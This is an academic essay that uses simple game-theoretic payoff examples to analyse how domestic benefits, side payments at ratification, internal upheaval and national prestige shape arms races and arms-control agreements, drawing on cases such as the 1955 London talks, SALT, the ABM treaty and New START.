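| A builds | 2 + d, −6 | −4 + d, −4 + d |

The domestic benefit, d, works like a subsidy. If a ship costs a government 4 and brings it 3 at home, the net cost is 1. Mutual building gives each side −4 + d, so a limit is worth 4 − d to each. If d is above 4 for both sides, both prefer the race and the game is Deadlock. The game is also Deadlock if d is above 4 for only one side. The earlier example, in which State A valued mutual building at 1, has the same order of preferences as a d of 5.

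When d is below 4, a limit is still worthwhile but harder to keep. A government that cheats gains 2 + d in the year of the breach, then gets −4 + d a year instead of 0, which is a milder punishment than before. With δ again as the weight on next year's payoff, the later losses add up to (4 − d)δ/(1 − δ). Cheating is not worthwhile as long as that sum is at least 2 + d, which requires δ to be at least (2 + d)/6. If the rival takes five years to notice, δ⁵ must be at least (2 + d)/6.

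| Domestic benefit (d) | Yearly value of a limit to each side | Gain from a year's breach | Lowest δ if the rival notices after a year | Lowest δ if the rival notices after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Domestic motives can therefore cause a limit to fail well before they are strong enough to produce Deadlock. Suppose a president values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, has a two-in-three chance of still being in office then, and does not care what happens to a successor. The effective δ is 0.6. This president would keep the limit if d were 0 and break it if d were 2, although both countries would still gain 2 a year from keeping it. An observer who saw only the breach might wrongly conclude that the president's country never wanted a limit.

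If only one state has the domestic motive, the other's threshold stays at one third. The agreement still fails, because it lasts only as long as both governments want to keep it.

### When the rival's restraint buys nothing

Even with a d of 5, State A is better off by 6 if B builds no ships, whatever A does itself. Baliga and Sjöström reach a similar result in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, using a model with three types of government. Their "very tough" type is the most inclined to arm, but its main aim in talks is to make its opponent less likely to arm.

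State A refuses an equal limit because it would lose 7 (2 + d) and gain only 6. The example allows only a choice between building everything and building nothing, which hides a possible deal. Suppose that the programmes can be divided, and that gains and losses shrink in proportion. If A gives up half its ships and B gives up four fifths, A loses 3.5 and gains 4.8, while B loses 1.6 and gains 3. Both do better than in the race. A government that rejects equal limits may therefore still accept unequal ones, though B's leaders might find it difficult to explain at home why they were cutting more than A.

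No such deal is possible in the pure case, where the builder neither gains from being ahead of its rival nor loses from being behind. It gets −4 + d if it builds and 0 if it does not, whatever the rival does. With a d of 3, it does not build. With a d of 5, it builds and gains 1, and no ratio, freeze or schedule of cuts would make it stop. It would stop in return for anything worth more than 1, but the rival would have to offer something other than limits on its own ships.

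Downs and colleagues sort arms races by the preferences behind them, including those of Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and the stag hunt. They leave out Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each would rather swerve alone than crash. A state with such preferences would rather fall behind than keep racing, so its race should end when one side gives way. Downs and colleagues think Chicken is too unstable to describe rivals who build against each other for years.

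Neither unilateral action, tacit bargaining nor negotiation can bring a Deadlock state to accept equal restraint while its preferences stay the same. If its rival cuts forces unilaterally, the Deadlock state gains a lead and keeps building. It has no reason to return a tacit concession. In formal negotiations, it can refuse a deal or keep talking while it builds.

A rival might instead try to make the other side's weapons less useful. Downs and colleagues consider new defences that make each enemy weapon 10 percent less effective. The enemy then has a reason to buy fewer weapons, because it gets less for its money, and a reason to buy more, because it needs more of them to destroy the same target. If a 10 percent rise in the price of destructive power leads it to want 10 percent less of it, the two effects cancel out. If it cuts back by less than that, it buys more weapons than before, and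 if it cuts back by more, it buys fewer. This calculation assumes that the buyer wants destructive power, whereas a buyer who wants work for a shipyard will order the same number of ships as before.

A government that prefers an arms race may also hide that preference, because voters and allies dislike an open refusal to disarm. Downs and his co-authors list such strategic misrepresentation as a source of uncertainty in arms races, along with imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation and control.

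### The disarmament talks of 1955

In the spring of 1955 a United Nations subcommittee of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada met in London to discuss disarmament. The Western governments had proposed ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men for the American, Soviet and Chinese forces and 650,000 each for the British and French, with a ban on nuclear weapons to follow in stages. On 10 May the Soviet delegation accepted those ceilings and much of the timetable, and offered to admit inspectors to ports, railway junctions and airfields. The French delegate, Jules Moch, thought the offer looked too good to be true.

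Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, judges that the two sides were by then close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty. But they never concluded one. In September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all the positions the United States had taken before the summer.

Two theories of cooperation address such situations. In Tit-for-Tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, a state starts by cooperating and then copies its rival's last move. In GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), which the psychologist Charles Osgood devised, a state announces a series of concessions to gradually reduce its rival's distrust. Both assume that the rival would like a deal if it could trust the other side.

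Evangelista tested this assumption against declassified American papers. He used records of National Security Council meetings on 19 May and 30 June 1955, and two memoranda from that June. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wrote the first, dated 16 June. The secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, wrote the second to President Eisenhower, dated 28 June. Reagan administration officials refused to release much of Wilson's memorandum in 1982, but Evangelista asked for a review and got the full text in July 1989.

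He concluded from the papers that the United States had not favoured an agreement at the time, so the game was Deadlock, not the Prisoner's Dilemma. If he is right, cleverer Soviet concessions would not have produced a treaty. Later events fit this reading. The Soviet government announced a cut of 640,000 men in August 1955 and another of 1.2 million in May 1956, and still got no treaty. But the result would have been the same if officials in Washington had not believed the announcements.

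Evangelista thinks the American reluctance supports critics of Tit-for-Tat who say it treats each state as a single actor and ignores domestic pressures to arm. He also doubts explanations that blame individual leaders' distrust, such as those behind GRIT. The American government was certainly divided. A December 1954 paper set out the differences between the State and Defense departments, and Evangelista contrasts what Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said in June 1955 with the Defense Department's position. But departments can disagree about strategy in good faith, so this division does not prove that anyone was protecting a budget.

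There were also strategic reasons to refuse. The nuclear balance in 1955 heavily favoured the United States and its allies, and NATO was counting on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet armies in Europe. West Germany had joined the alliance on 9 May, the day before the Soviet offer, and was preparing to raise an army. The Soviets acknowledged in their proposal that a state might be able to make nuclear weapons in secret despite the inspectors. Even without an arms industry to please, an American government could have refused the terms on these grounds. Eisenhower also wanted smaller defence budgets, so not all the domestic pressure favoured arming.

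The problem of hidden bombs also makes it harder to tell whether the 1955 talks were a case of Deadlock. A state that would welcome mutual restraint but expects its rival to cheat will refuse a limit just as a Deadlock state would. To establish Deadlock, a historian has to find officials who rejected a limit they expected both sides to keep. Evangelista's claim that Washington did not favour an agreement implies something like this, but in 1955 nobody could offer such a limit on nuclear weapons. Washington's reluctance probably had both domestic and strategic causes. The talks are good evidence that two governments' proposals can come close even when one government does not want a treaty, but much weaker evidence that domestic motives were the cause.

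### Getting a treaty past one's own side

Miller examined twenty-five years of American arms control and concluded that domestic obstacles regularly defeated agreements that made sense on their merits. President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but in 1963 he settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests, because he could not win over the Joint Chiefs and believed the Senate would not ratify a full ban without their support. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that began in 1969, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. Miller attributes this partly to opposition from the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Chiefs, whose consent would have required too much in return. Kissinger blamed the Soviets for preventing serious discussion of the idea.

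President Carter observed that SALT II, which he signed in 1979, had taken as much negotiation inside the United States as with the Soviet Union. He then failed to get it ratified. Ratification needs two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Suppose that 66 senators put d, the domestic benefit of building, at 1 and 34 put it at 5. The average is about 2.4, well below the Deadlock threshold of 4, but the treaty still fails. In such a system, the outcome depends on the d of the senator who casts the deciding vote.

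Elections cause further delay. President Ford put a nearly finished SALT II on hold in 1976 while Ronald Reagan challenged him for the Republican nomination. A new administration then spends about a year reviewing what its predecessor did. By Miller's count, as many as two years in every four may be bad for arms control.

Presidents often have to make concessions at home to win support for arms agreements. In 1972, Defense Secretary Laird and the Joint Chiefs said fairly explicitly that they would back the first SALT agreements only if the administration supported a broad programme of new strategic weapons. Between 1971 and 1980, a period that spanned both rounds of SALT, the number of deployed American warheads doubled and the Soviet number tripled. When a government promises new weapons to win support for an agreement, the agreement may shift a buildup from one category of weapons to another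 without making it smaller.

Miller's cases fit a domestic benefit somewhat below 4 better than they fit Deadlock. In most of them a president wanted a limit and got a weaker or later one, and a determined president could sometimes overcome the opposition. Some obstacles came from abroad. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 helped prevent ratification of SALT II, although it did so through American public opinion. Miller says little about the Soviet side because outsiders knew little about it, but he reports a private Soviet claim that Leonid Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to reach an earlier accord.

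### Why talks do not prove that a bargain exists

Maurer argues that years of negotiation do not prove that two governments have something to agree on. In his account, states pursue arms control to disarm, to make the military balance more stable, or to gain an advantage, and often for more than one of these purposes at once. A state that seeks an advantage may hope to restrict the weapons its rival is good at making, or to postpone a contest until it is better prepared.

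His main case is the 1972 treaty on ABMs. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted a twelve-site system called Safeguard because they believed American electronics would outclass anything the Soviets could build. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. By that autumn Laird and Packard could see that Congress would not fund twelve sites any time soon, so they began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. The State Department and the government's arms control agency also wanted strict limits, but for a different reason. They thought ABMs were dangerous whichever side had them.

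In the summer of 1970 the Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites after all. The Defense Department changed its position and by 1971 was insisting on four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon eventually accepted equality, and the treaty allowed each side two sites. Laird's camp kept the right to test the technology and to withdraw from the treaty. The United States announced in 2001 that it would withdraw.

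Other historians also doubt that a shared wish for stability explains the Cold War talks. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that both superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) disputes the common view that the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, rested on a shared idea of strategic stability, although the treaty's preamble endorses one.

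These findings make talks weaker evidence of a bargaining range. A signed treaty is better evidence, because both governments preferred it to no treaty, even if each hoped to come out ahead. Maurer suggests that both can hope for this because they may gain different kinds of advantage or disagree about how the treaty will work out over time.

In the ABM case, domestic politics made a limit more attractive to the Defense Department. If Congress refused to pay while the Soviets built, the United States would hold back alone, at −6 in the worked example, so a limit would be worth 6 to it instead of 4. But if the Soviet government had been certain that Congress would refuse, it would have had no reason to accept 0 under a limit when it could get 2 by building alone. The Soviet government could not be certain, because the vice president had to cast a tie-breaking vote.

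## The case that domestic motives can be compensated

A government that builds ships to please its own voters may not care what its rival builds, but it will usually want something else that the rival could give it. The domestic motive means that the rival has to offer more in exchange for a limit, and has to offer something other than a limit on its own ships. The two governments can still make a deal as long as the limit saves them more than the builder loses at home.

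### How much compensation suits both sides

Suppose that in the worked example only State A has a domestic benefit, d, and that it is 6. If both states build, A gets 2 (the domestic benefit of 6 minus the cost of 4) and B gets −4. If both hold back, each gets 0, which leaves A worse off by 2 and B better off by 4 than if both build. A will refuse mutual restraint on its own, but if B also pays A 3, each state is better off by 1 than in the race. Any payment between 2 and 4 makes both better off.

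As A's domestic benefit d rises, so does the smallest payment A will accept, d − 4. B will pay at most 4, so the range of payments acceptable to both closes at d = 8. Eight is also the total the two states spend on ships that cancel each other out. If both states have a domestic benefit, a deal is possible only if their benefits add up to less than 8. If the benefits are equal, the range closes when each reaches 4, beyond which the game is Deadlock for both.

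| A's domestic benefit | Least A would accept | Most B would pay if it has no domestic benefit | Most B would pay if its own domestic benefit is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 (no deal) |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 (no deal) |

The range also depends on what the ships cost. If they cost 5 instead of 4, a race would waste 10, and the range would exist as long as A's benefit was below 10. Similarly, Chatham House (2026) expects that nuclear arms control may become attractive again once the economic pressure of racing is apparent. But much of what a government spends on ships goes to its own shipyards. A more expensive ship may bring more wages to the port towns, so d may rise with the cost.

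A paid limit is also harder to keep. Suppose B pays 3 at the end of each year in which A has built nothing. If A cheats, it gets 8 that year instead of 3, and then 2 a year in the race that follows. It gains 5 once and loses 1 in every later year, so it will keep the deal only if δ, the weight it gives to next year's payoff, is at least 5/6. B could also cheat, by building ships and keeping its money, and its threshold is the same. Without domestic benefits the threshold was 1/3. A bigger payment would lower A's threshold but raise B's.

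A could instead reduce its loss at home. Suppose its government gives the shipyards ferries to build as a substitute, and this preserves 3 of the 6. Ignoring what the ferries cost, A gets 3 under a mutual limit and 2 in a race, so equal restraint is enough again and B pays nothing. B might still help by ordering some of the ferries.

Western governments tried a version of this after the Soviet Union collapsed. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow used American, European and Japanese money to pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. The money reached people whose jobs were at risk, but the program did not test whether funding such work can persuade a government to limit its arms, because the donors mainly feared that unemployed scientists would sell their skills abroad.

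A rival can also compensate the builder by recognizing its rank or by helping its leader win votes. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), on international bargaining before a vote, argues that a foreign government's offers can influence a leader's election at home. A leader who expects a naval limit to lose him the port towns might accept it if the rival also opened its market to his country's grain, winning him the farming districts.

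### Two negotiations at once

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy in 1988 as a two-level game. A head of government bargains with a foreign government at one table and, at another, with the legislators, generals or party leaders at home who can block a treaty. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the agreements that the people at home would approve. Two countries can conclude a treaty only if their win-sets overlap.

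In the earlier example of two unequal navies, the stronger government would go no higher than 70 percent, and the weaker one's admirals and shipbuilders held out for 80. Suppose the weaker government persuades them to settle for 65 by guaranteeing repair work. The two governments can now agree on any ratio from 65 to 70 percent, although the stronger one has offered nothing new.

A small win-set can also help a president bargain with a rival. A president who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything weaker may win more concessions, an idea that goes back to Thomas Schelling. Those concessions then replace what the president would otherwise have to offer senators. But senators can demand more after the president has signed, when the terms with the rival are already fixed.

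### What presidents paid for ratification

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, studied what American presidents concede at home to win support for agreements with rivals. They started from the saying that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader with a hawkish reputation can make peace more easily than a dove. They argue that a dove could have gone too, but would have had to make larger concessions at home.

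In their model, a country spends a share m of its resources on its military while the rival spends a share n. Each politician's payoff is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + n). The first term is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of some international prize, multiplied by g, the weight the politician gives the prize. Hawks have a higher g than doves. If the rival spends 10 percent, a dove with a g of 0.4 would also like to spend 10 percent, while a hawk with a g of 0.9 would like to spend 20 percent.

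If the country now spends 15 percent, the dove wants a cut whether or not the rival makes one. Senators who know less than the president therefore cannot tell whether a dove signed a treaty because it was safe or would have signed any treaty. They have less reason to distrust a hawk's treaty, because a hawk would not agree to cut weapons if the rival were likely to cheat.

A dovish president therefore needs an endorser, a senator who knows the subject and whom colleagues regard as tough. The president can win the endorsement with a side payment, usually more military spending in an area that the treaty does not cover. The endorser's colleagues can learn from the endorsement even when everybody knows the president bought it. The endorser has the same information as the president and would demand a larger side payment to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break, so other senators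 can infer from a modest side payment that the treaty is probably safe.

Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms control treaties that the United States signed after 1945 with the Soviet Union or Russia, in some cases alongside other countries. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate eventually approved them all. Democrats signed six, and two of those failed. Carter withdrew SALT II, and the Senate voted down a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1999. With so few treaties, the difference in ratification rates is not statistically significant. The stronger evidence comes from two pairs of treaties, each with one treaty signed by a Republican president and one by a Democrat.

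In the first pair, Nixon won the Joint Chiefs' support for SALT I partly by backing the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kissinger later described these as steps the administration was "determined to do anyway", so Nixon gave up little by agreeing to them. Carter, by contrast, had cancelled the B-1 and wanted deep cuts. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia with a reputation for military expertise, told Carter he would support SALT II only in return for a larger defence budget. In August 1979 Nunn and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent, against the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted, then announced about 4 percent on 12 December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and no concession could then have persuaded enough senators that the treaty was safe.

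The second pair came after the Cold War. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads, and the Senate approved it unanimously after few concessions. Barack Obama's New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550. By some counts New START cut less than Bush's treaty, because it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber carried. Yet Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010. After Republican gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years.

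Much of this was meant to win over Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona whom his party had more or less put in charge of the negotiation. Officials had at least thirty exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010, but he still withdrew his support. Obama left the money in the package and found another endorser, Bob Corker of Tennessee, and the treaty passed by 71 votes to 26.

The two treaties differed in more than the president's reputation. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, New START had a new inspection system for senators to scrutinise, and the parties had grown further apart. The $85 billion also overstates Obama's concession, because he agreed that some modernisation was necessary. Still, he said the sum was more than he would have preferred, as one would expect if he was offering it in exchange for votes.

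Many of the senators said they were worried about Russia, and a senator who wants weapons for that reason has no domestic motive in the strict sense. A senator who wants to deny the president a victory does have one, because that wish does not depend on what Russia builds. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, this senator behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator without the partisan motive. Either can be won over if the president offers enough compensation. The four cases therefore support the claim that compensation can get a treaty past domestic opponents. They are weaker evidence about a government whose own leaders want to build, since in each case the president wanted the treaty.

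### Domestic upheaval as an opening

What people at home will accept can also change without compensation, for instance when a leader falls or mass protests break out. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that such upheaval makes arms control more likely. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, so they are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, which are not bargains as defined here.

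Her explanation concerns what each government believes about its rival. A government is most uncertain when it puts the chance that its rival is likely to cheat at 50 percent, and has a firm opinion at 10 or 90 percent. A new leader or a wave of unrest in the rival country moves the estimate towards 50 percent, because policy there might change, even if nobody knows in which direction.

Vaynman describes two ways in which this can lead to a treaty, which she calls hedging and risking. In hedging, governments that trusted each other, and so relied on an informal understanding, may start to write it down and add some light reporting. In risking, governments that expected to be cheated, and so had no agreement, may now find cooperation worth the risk, provided they can inspect each other closely.

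A made-up example, simpler than her model, shows how doubt can help. State B is considering a five-year limit with State A. B would lose 20 by racing for five years. Under a limit without inspections, B loses nothing if A complies and 30 if A cheats throughout. With inspections, B loses 1 a year to the inspections themselves, but they expose cheating after the first year, and both states then start racing. B therefore loses 5 in total if A complies and 23 if A cheats.

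| Chance that A cheats | B's expected loss from racing | From a limit without inspections | From a limit with inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| 90% | 20 | 27 | 21.2 |

In this example, B would rather race if it thinks A is 90 percent likely to cheat. If a change of leader in A lowers that estimate to 50 percent, B prefers a limit with inspections, even though it still thinks A is as likely to cheat as not. At 10 percent, B does not think inspections are worth the money. Inspections become worthwhile at about 42 percent, and above about 83 percent B prefers a race even to an inspected limit.

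In her dissertation, Vaynman (2014) tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Using statistical models that controlled for other influences, she found that agreements became more likely after changes of leadership and after public unrest. As she had predicted, the effect on inspections depended on the two states' previous relations.

The result fits Vaynman's theory, but it could also have a simpler explanation. She notes that unrest may be a sign that a government faces a new choice between welfare and military spending. Such a government may sign because weapons have become less popular at home, in which case d has fallen and the rival's uncertainty explains little of the decision.

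Vaynman's main case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 10 September 1987, three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's senior officials met him in Miami to settle how much inspection to demand. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had already been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

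Kydd sees concessions that reassured the West, while Vaynman sees two sides that could reach agreement while still unsure of each other. The intrusive inspections they demanded are evidence of that uncertainty. The argument in the hotel room supports her account of the American side. She has less evidence for the Soviet side, where precise accounts are scarce and she has to infer that leaders wondered whether American policy was changing.

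Her theory assumes that there are gains from mutual restraint and explains when states reach agreements to obtain them. It does not explain whether a state that builds for domestic reasons would accept such an agreement. In a race between two states that each have a d of 5, there are no gains from mutual restraint, so uncertainty about cheating would make no difference. Upheaval could help there only by bringing in a government with a lower d.

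Instability at home can also make a deal harder to reach. Biffi and Winkler, who study economic agreements, use Putnam's framework to argue that a negotiator cannot judge how much support a treaty will have when domestic preferences shift quickly. They call this a volatile win-set. The two findings are compatible, because a new leader may give the rival a reason to negotiate and also be unable to get the treaty through parliament.

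### What can go wrong with a payment

Paying a state to stop building may encourage others to start. A state that does not care about its rival's fleet and has a d of 3 would be 1 worse off if it built, so it has no programme. If it expected 3 a year for giving one up, it would make sense to build for a year, lose 1 and then collect. A state that already builds can exaggerate its domestic benefit to get a larger payment. The 1994 agreement with North Korea promised the country reactors and fuel oil in return for freezing its plutonium programme, and critics complained that it rewarded bad behaviour. Substitute work is less open to this abuse than cash, because a state with no idle shipyards gains little from an order for ferries.

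Money paid to a country may also fail to reach the people who gain from building. Putnam argued that negotiators should value a side payment by how much it improves the chance of ratification, regardless of its value to the country as a whole. In the earlier Senate example, 66 members put d at 1 and 34 put it at 5. A limit leaves each of the 34 worse off by 1, and the treaty needs one of their votes. A trade concession worth 20, spread evenly over the hundred senators, gives each of them 0.2 and changes no votes. A contract worth 1.5 to one of the 34 is enough to win the vote, though the other 33 may then hold out for contracts of their own.

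Foreign governments would struggle to target payments this precisely. A foreign contract for a single senator's state would look like a bribe, and Kreps and colleagues point out that even a president's favours can discredit a treaty's endorser if those favours are unrelated to defence. A senator who has to vouch for the treaty's safety can ask for weapons more respectably than for unrelated favours.

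So the side deal may add weapons of another kind. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, cites the assurances that accompanied SALT I, one of which was to maximise strategic capabilities within the limits of the agreements. He thought the early evidence suggested that SALT I had encouraged a race in technology. In the worked example, suppose A gives up its ships but builds other weapons with the same workforce. If these threaten B half as much as the ships would, B loses 3 under the limit instead of 4 in the race, so it still prefers the limit. If they are more than two thirds as threatening, B prefers the race. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, which suggests they thought the treaties were still worth having.

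Weapons promised in exchange for an arms limit may also outlast that limit. New START expired in February 2026, and Stratfor (2026) expected this to intensify a nuclear buildup that was already under way. The ten years covered by Obama's promise were over by then, and nobody can take back money already spent on the arsenal.

### Arms control that begins at home

Gray also reports a more radical view, that arms control depends mostly on politics within each country. On this view, the long diplomatic sessions in Geneva or Helsinki were a minor part of arms control, and outsiders would do better to encourage the people in the rival's government who want fewer weapons. Gray credits the fullest version of this view to the political scientist Franklyn Griffiths. It fits a remark by Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised President Kennedy, that the United States and the Soviet Union were each running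 an arms race with themselves.

If that is literally true of a state, it may not need a foreign bargain. A builder with a d of 6 that does not care whether it is ahead of or behind its rival gets 2 from building. If its government finds the shipyards other work that preserves 3 of the 6, again ignoring the cost of that work, it does better by stopping and will do so with or without a treaty. State A in the worked example is different because it also fears falling behind. With the same substitute, A gets −3 if it holds back while B builds, and 2 if it builds too. Reform at home makes A willing to accept an equal limit, but A still needs B to agree to one.

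Gray had reservations about the domestic explanation. He suspected that scholars had exaggerated how freely officials could pursue their own departments' interests, and he doubted that findings about Washington would hold for more closed governments. A foreign government that wanted to strengthen those in Moscow who opposed a buildup would first have had to identify them.

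## Whether prestige can be shared between rivals

Prestige, meaning a state's standing with other states or with its own public, sometimes depends on what a rival builds, whereas a shipyard's need for orders does not. A king may want a battleship because great kings have them, because he wants a larger one than his rival's, or because he hopes the great powers will invite him to their conferences. Each motive produces the same order for the shipyard, but a rival could satisfy some of them without any ships being built.

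### What prestige does to the worked example

Suppose prestige comes from owning the ships, and any state that has them gains 5, whatever its rival has. This works like a domestic benefit of 5. Mutual building is worth 1 to each state, and the result is Deadlock.

Suppose the prestige, worth 5, goes to whichever state is stronger, and the two split it at 2.5 each if they are equal. Each state gets 2.5 if both hold back and −1.5 if both build. A limit is still worth 4 to each, as it was without prestige, because they split the prize in both cases. But cheating is more tempting. A state that builds alone gets 7 instead of 2.5, then −1.5 a year once its rival responds. It will keep the limit only if δ, the weight on next year's payoff, is at least 4.5/8.5, or about 0.53, compared with 1/3 before.

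A state may also want recognition as an equal. If other powers grant this only to states with ships, it works like prestige from ownership, and State A prefers the race. But State B could offer to treat A as an equal as part of a limit. If recognition is worth 5 to A, A would get 5 under the limit and 1 in the race, and its threshold would fall back to 1/3. Recognition then compensates A for accepting the limit, and B gives up little by offering it if A would otherwise win it by building.

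| Source of State A's prestige | A's payoff if both hold back | A's payoff if both build | A's gain from a year's breach | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prestige | 0 | −4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Owning the ships | 0 | 1 | 7 | None (Deadlock) |
| Being stronger, with the prize split at parity | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Recognition, which B grants with the limit | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

Splitting the prize works only if a tie is worth something. Suppose instead that clear first place is worth 10, a tie is worth nothing, and each state has an even chance of winning a race. The race is then worth 1 to each on average (half of 10, minus the cost of 4, with the military gains and losses cancelling out), so each would rather race than accept parity. If both insist on first place, no ratio satisfies both, because only one can be ahead.

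### Weapons as badges

In *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (2006), the political scientist Barry O'Neill proposes that a state holds prestige when the members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, and this gives it perceived power in the group. In a later essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*, he separates prestige from reputation. A state has a reputation if others think it is accomplished, and prestige, roughly, if each of them also thinks that the rest think so. The difference matters when small countries are taking sides, since a country that wants to join the larger coalition has to guess which side its neighbours will choose.

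O'Neill argues that prestige of this sort needs a clear public line. A bomb is either nuclear or not, and a Moon landing either succeeds or fails, whereas literacy rises gradually and nobody can be sure when everyone else has noticed. He searched databases of historical studies and found writers crediting countries with prestige for owning colonies, aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines and supersonic airliners. This is decent evidence about which achievements people find prestigious, but weaker evidence about why governments wanted them, because a bomb built out of fear brings the same prestige as one built for show. O'Neill answers that the military reasons were often poor. He says India's bomb left it less secure because Pakistan then built one too. But governments can misjudge their own safety, so a bomb that made a country less secure may still have been built out of fear.

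If prestige depends on reaching a fixed level of arms, both rivals in the table's Deadlock could gain from a partial limit. Suppose that a full programme is four ships costing 1 each, and that the first ship brings all 5 of the prestige. A limit of one ship each gives both states 4, compared with 1 in the race. If the military gains and losses shrink in proportion to the number of ships, the threshold for keeping the limit is again 1/3. Rivals who would both reject a ban might therefore accept a low ceiling. This would not work for a state that had to own more ships than its rival to feel important.

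O'Neill also suggests that a state can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by refraining from using it. A rich country with a large nuclear industry and no bomb may look as though it has nothing to prove. A poor country without a bomb just looks unable to make one, so the states that most want prestige gain the least of it from restraint.

Gilady, in *The Price of Prestige* (2018), argues that states buy some things because they are expensive. She borrows the idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who coined "conspicuous consumption" in 1899 for spending meant to show off wealth. Her cases include peacekeeping, scientific expeditions and aircraft carriers, among them China's. If she is right, the domestic benefit, d, may rise with a ship's price because of prestige as well as wages, and rising costs may not push rivals towards a limit.

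Gilady's peacekeeping case shows how this kind of prestige can fade. According to an Independent Institute review of her book, the three largest contributors of United Nations peacekeepers in 1990 were Canada, Finland and Austria. By 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda. Gilady thinks peacekeeping lost its value as a status symbol once so many countries could afford it. That may be part of the reason, but the UN also pays governments a flat rate for each soldier, which is worth more to a poor country than to a rich one. The reviewer also complains that Gilady says little about why some states seek prestige this way and others do not. Brazil acquired an aircraft carrier, for instance, while Argentina did not.

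Gilady's examples suggest that states can show off without weapons. In the 1760s and 1870s governments paid for expeditions to watch Venus cross the face of the sun, and China and India now give foreign aid though they are still developing countries. But she expects states to compete in good works mostly in stable regions where force is very unlikely. Two rivals that fear each other would probably find it harder to replace warships with foreign aid.

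### Ranking above the rival

In *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009), Wohlforth is more pessimistic about sharing. He argues that people care about their status relative to others even when it brings them no wealth or safety. Great powers that are closely matched cannot easily tell which ranks higher, so more of them are dissatisfied and compete. When one power dominates, there is less to dispute. If he is right, the naval parity that splits the prize in the worked example could make the contest worse.

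His evidence for the underlying motive comes from psychological and sociological studies of individuals. Leaders are individuals too, but a cabinet's decision to pay for a fleet is very different from one person's resentment of a colleague's promotion. His argument also concerns the actual distribution of power, whereas a treaty sets a ratio publicly. A written ratio might remove the ambiguity that worries him, or it might publicly confirm the lower-ranked state's inferior position, which is how many Japanese officers came to see the ratio that Japan accepted at Washington in 1922.

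Public humiliation seems to make contests for prestige more likely. Barnhart (2013) finds in her dissertation that states are more willing to spend on prestige after a humiliating event because they fear losing influence. If the humiliated state is close enough in influence to the dominant one, the dominant state matches its spending and a race begins. She illustrates this with the European scramble for African colonies and the nuclear race for parity during the Cold War. This gives a government reason to let a rival save face in arms talks, even when it could force the rival to accept a worse deal.

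Larson and Shevchenko (2010), in *Status Seekers*, see more room for sharing. They use social identity theory, a psychological theory of how groups seek a positive and distinctive identity. In their version, a state that wants higher status can imitate the leading states and hope to join them, compete with them directly, or find some other quality to be admired for, which they call social creativity. Social creativity could help rivals who both want to be first, because they could be first in different things. In the example where first place is worth 10, State B would accept second place in ships if first place in something else were worth more than 1 to it and being slightly behind did not endanger it.

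Whether rivals can share prestige depends on what audiences admire. If everyone judges countries by their navies, a country will gain little prestige from its literature. Social identity theory also changes meaning when scholars apply it to states. Psychologists had in mind a person who leaves one group to join a better-regarded one, but a country can't do this because it is itself the group.

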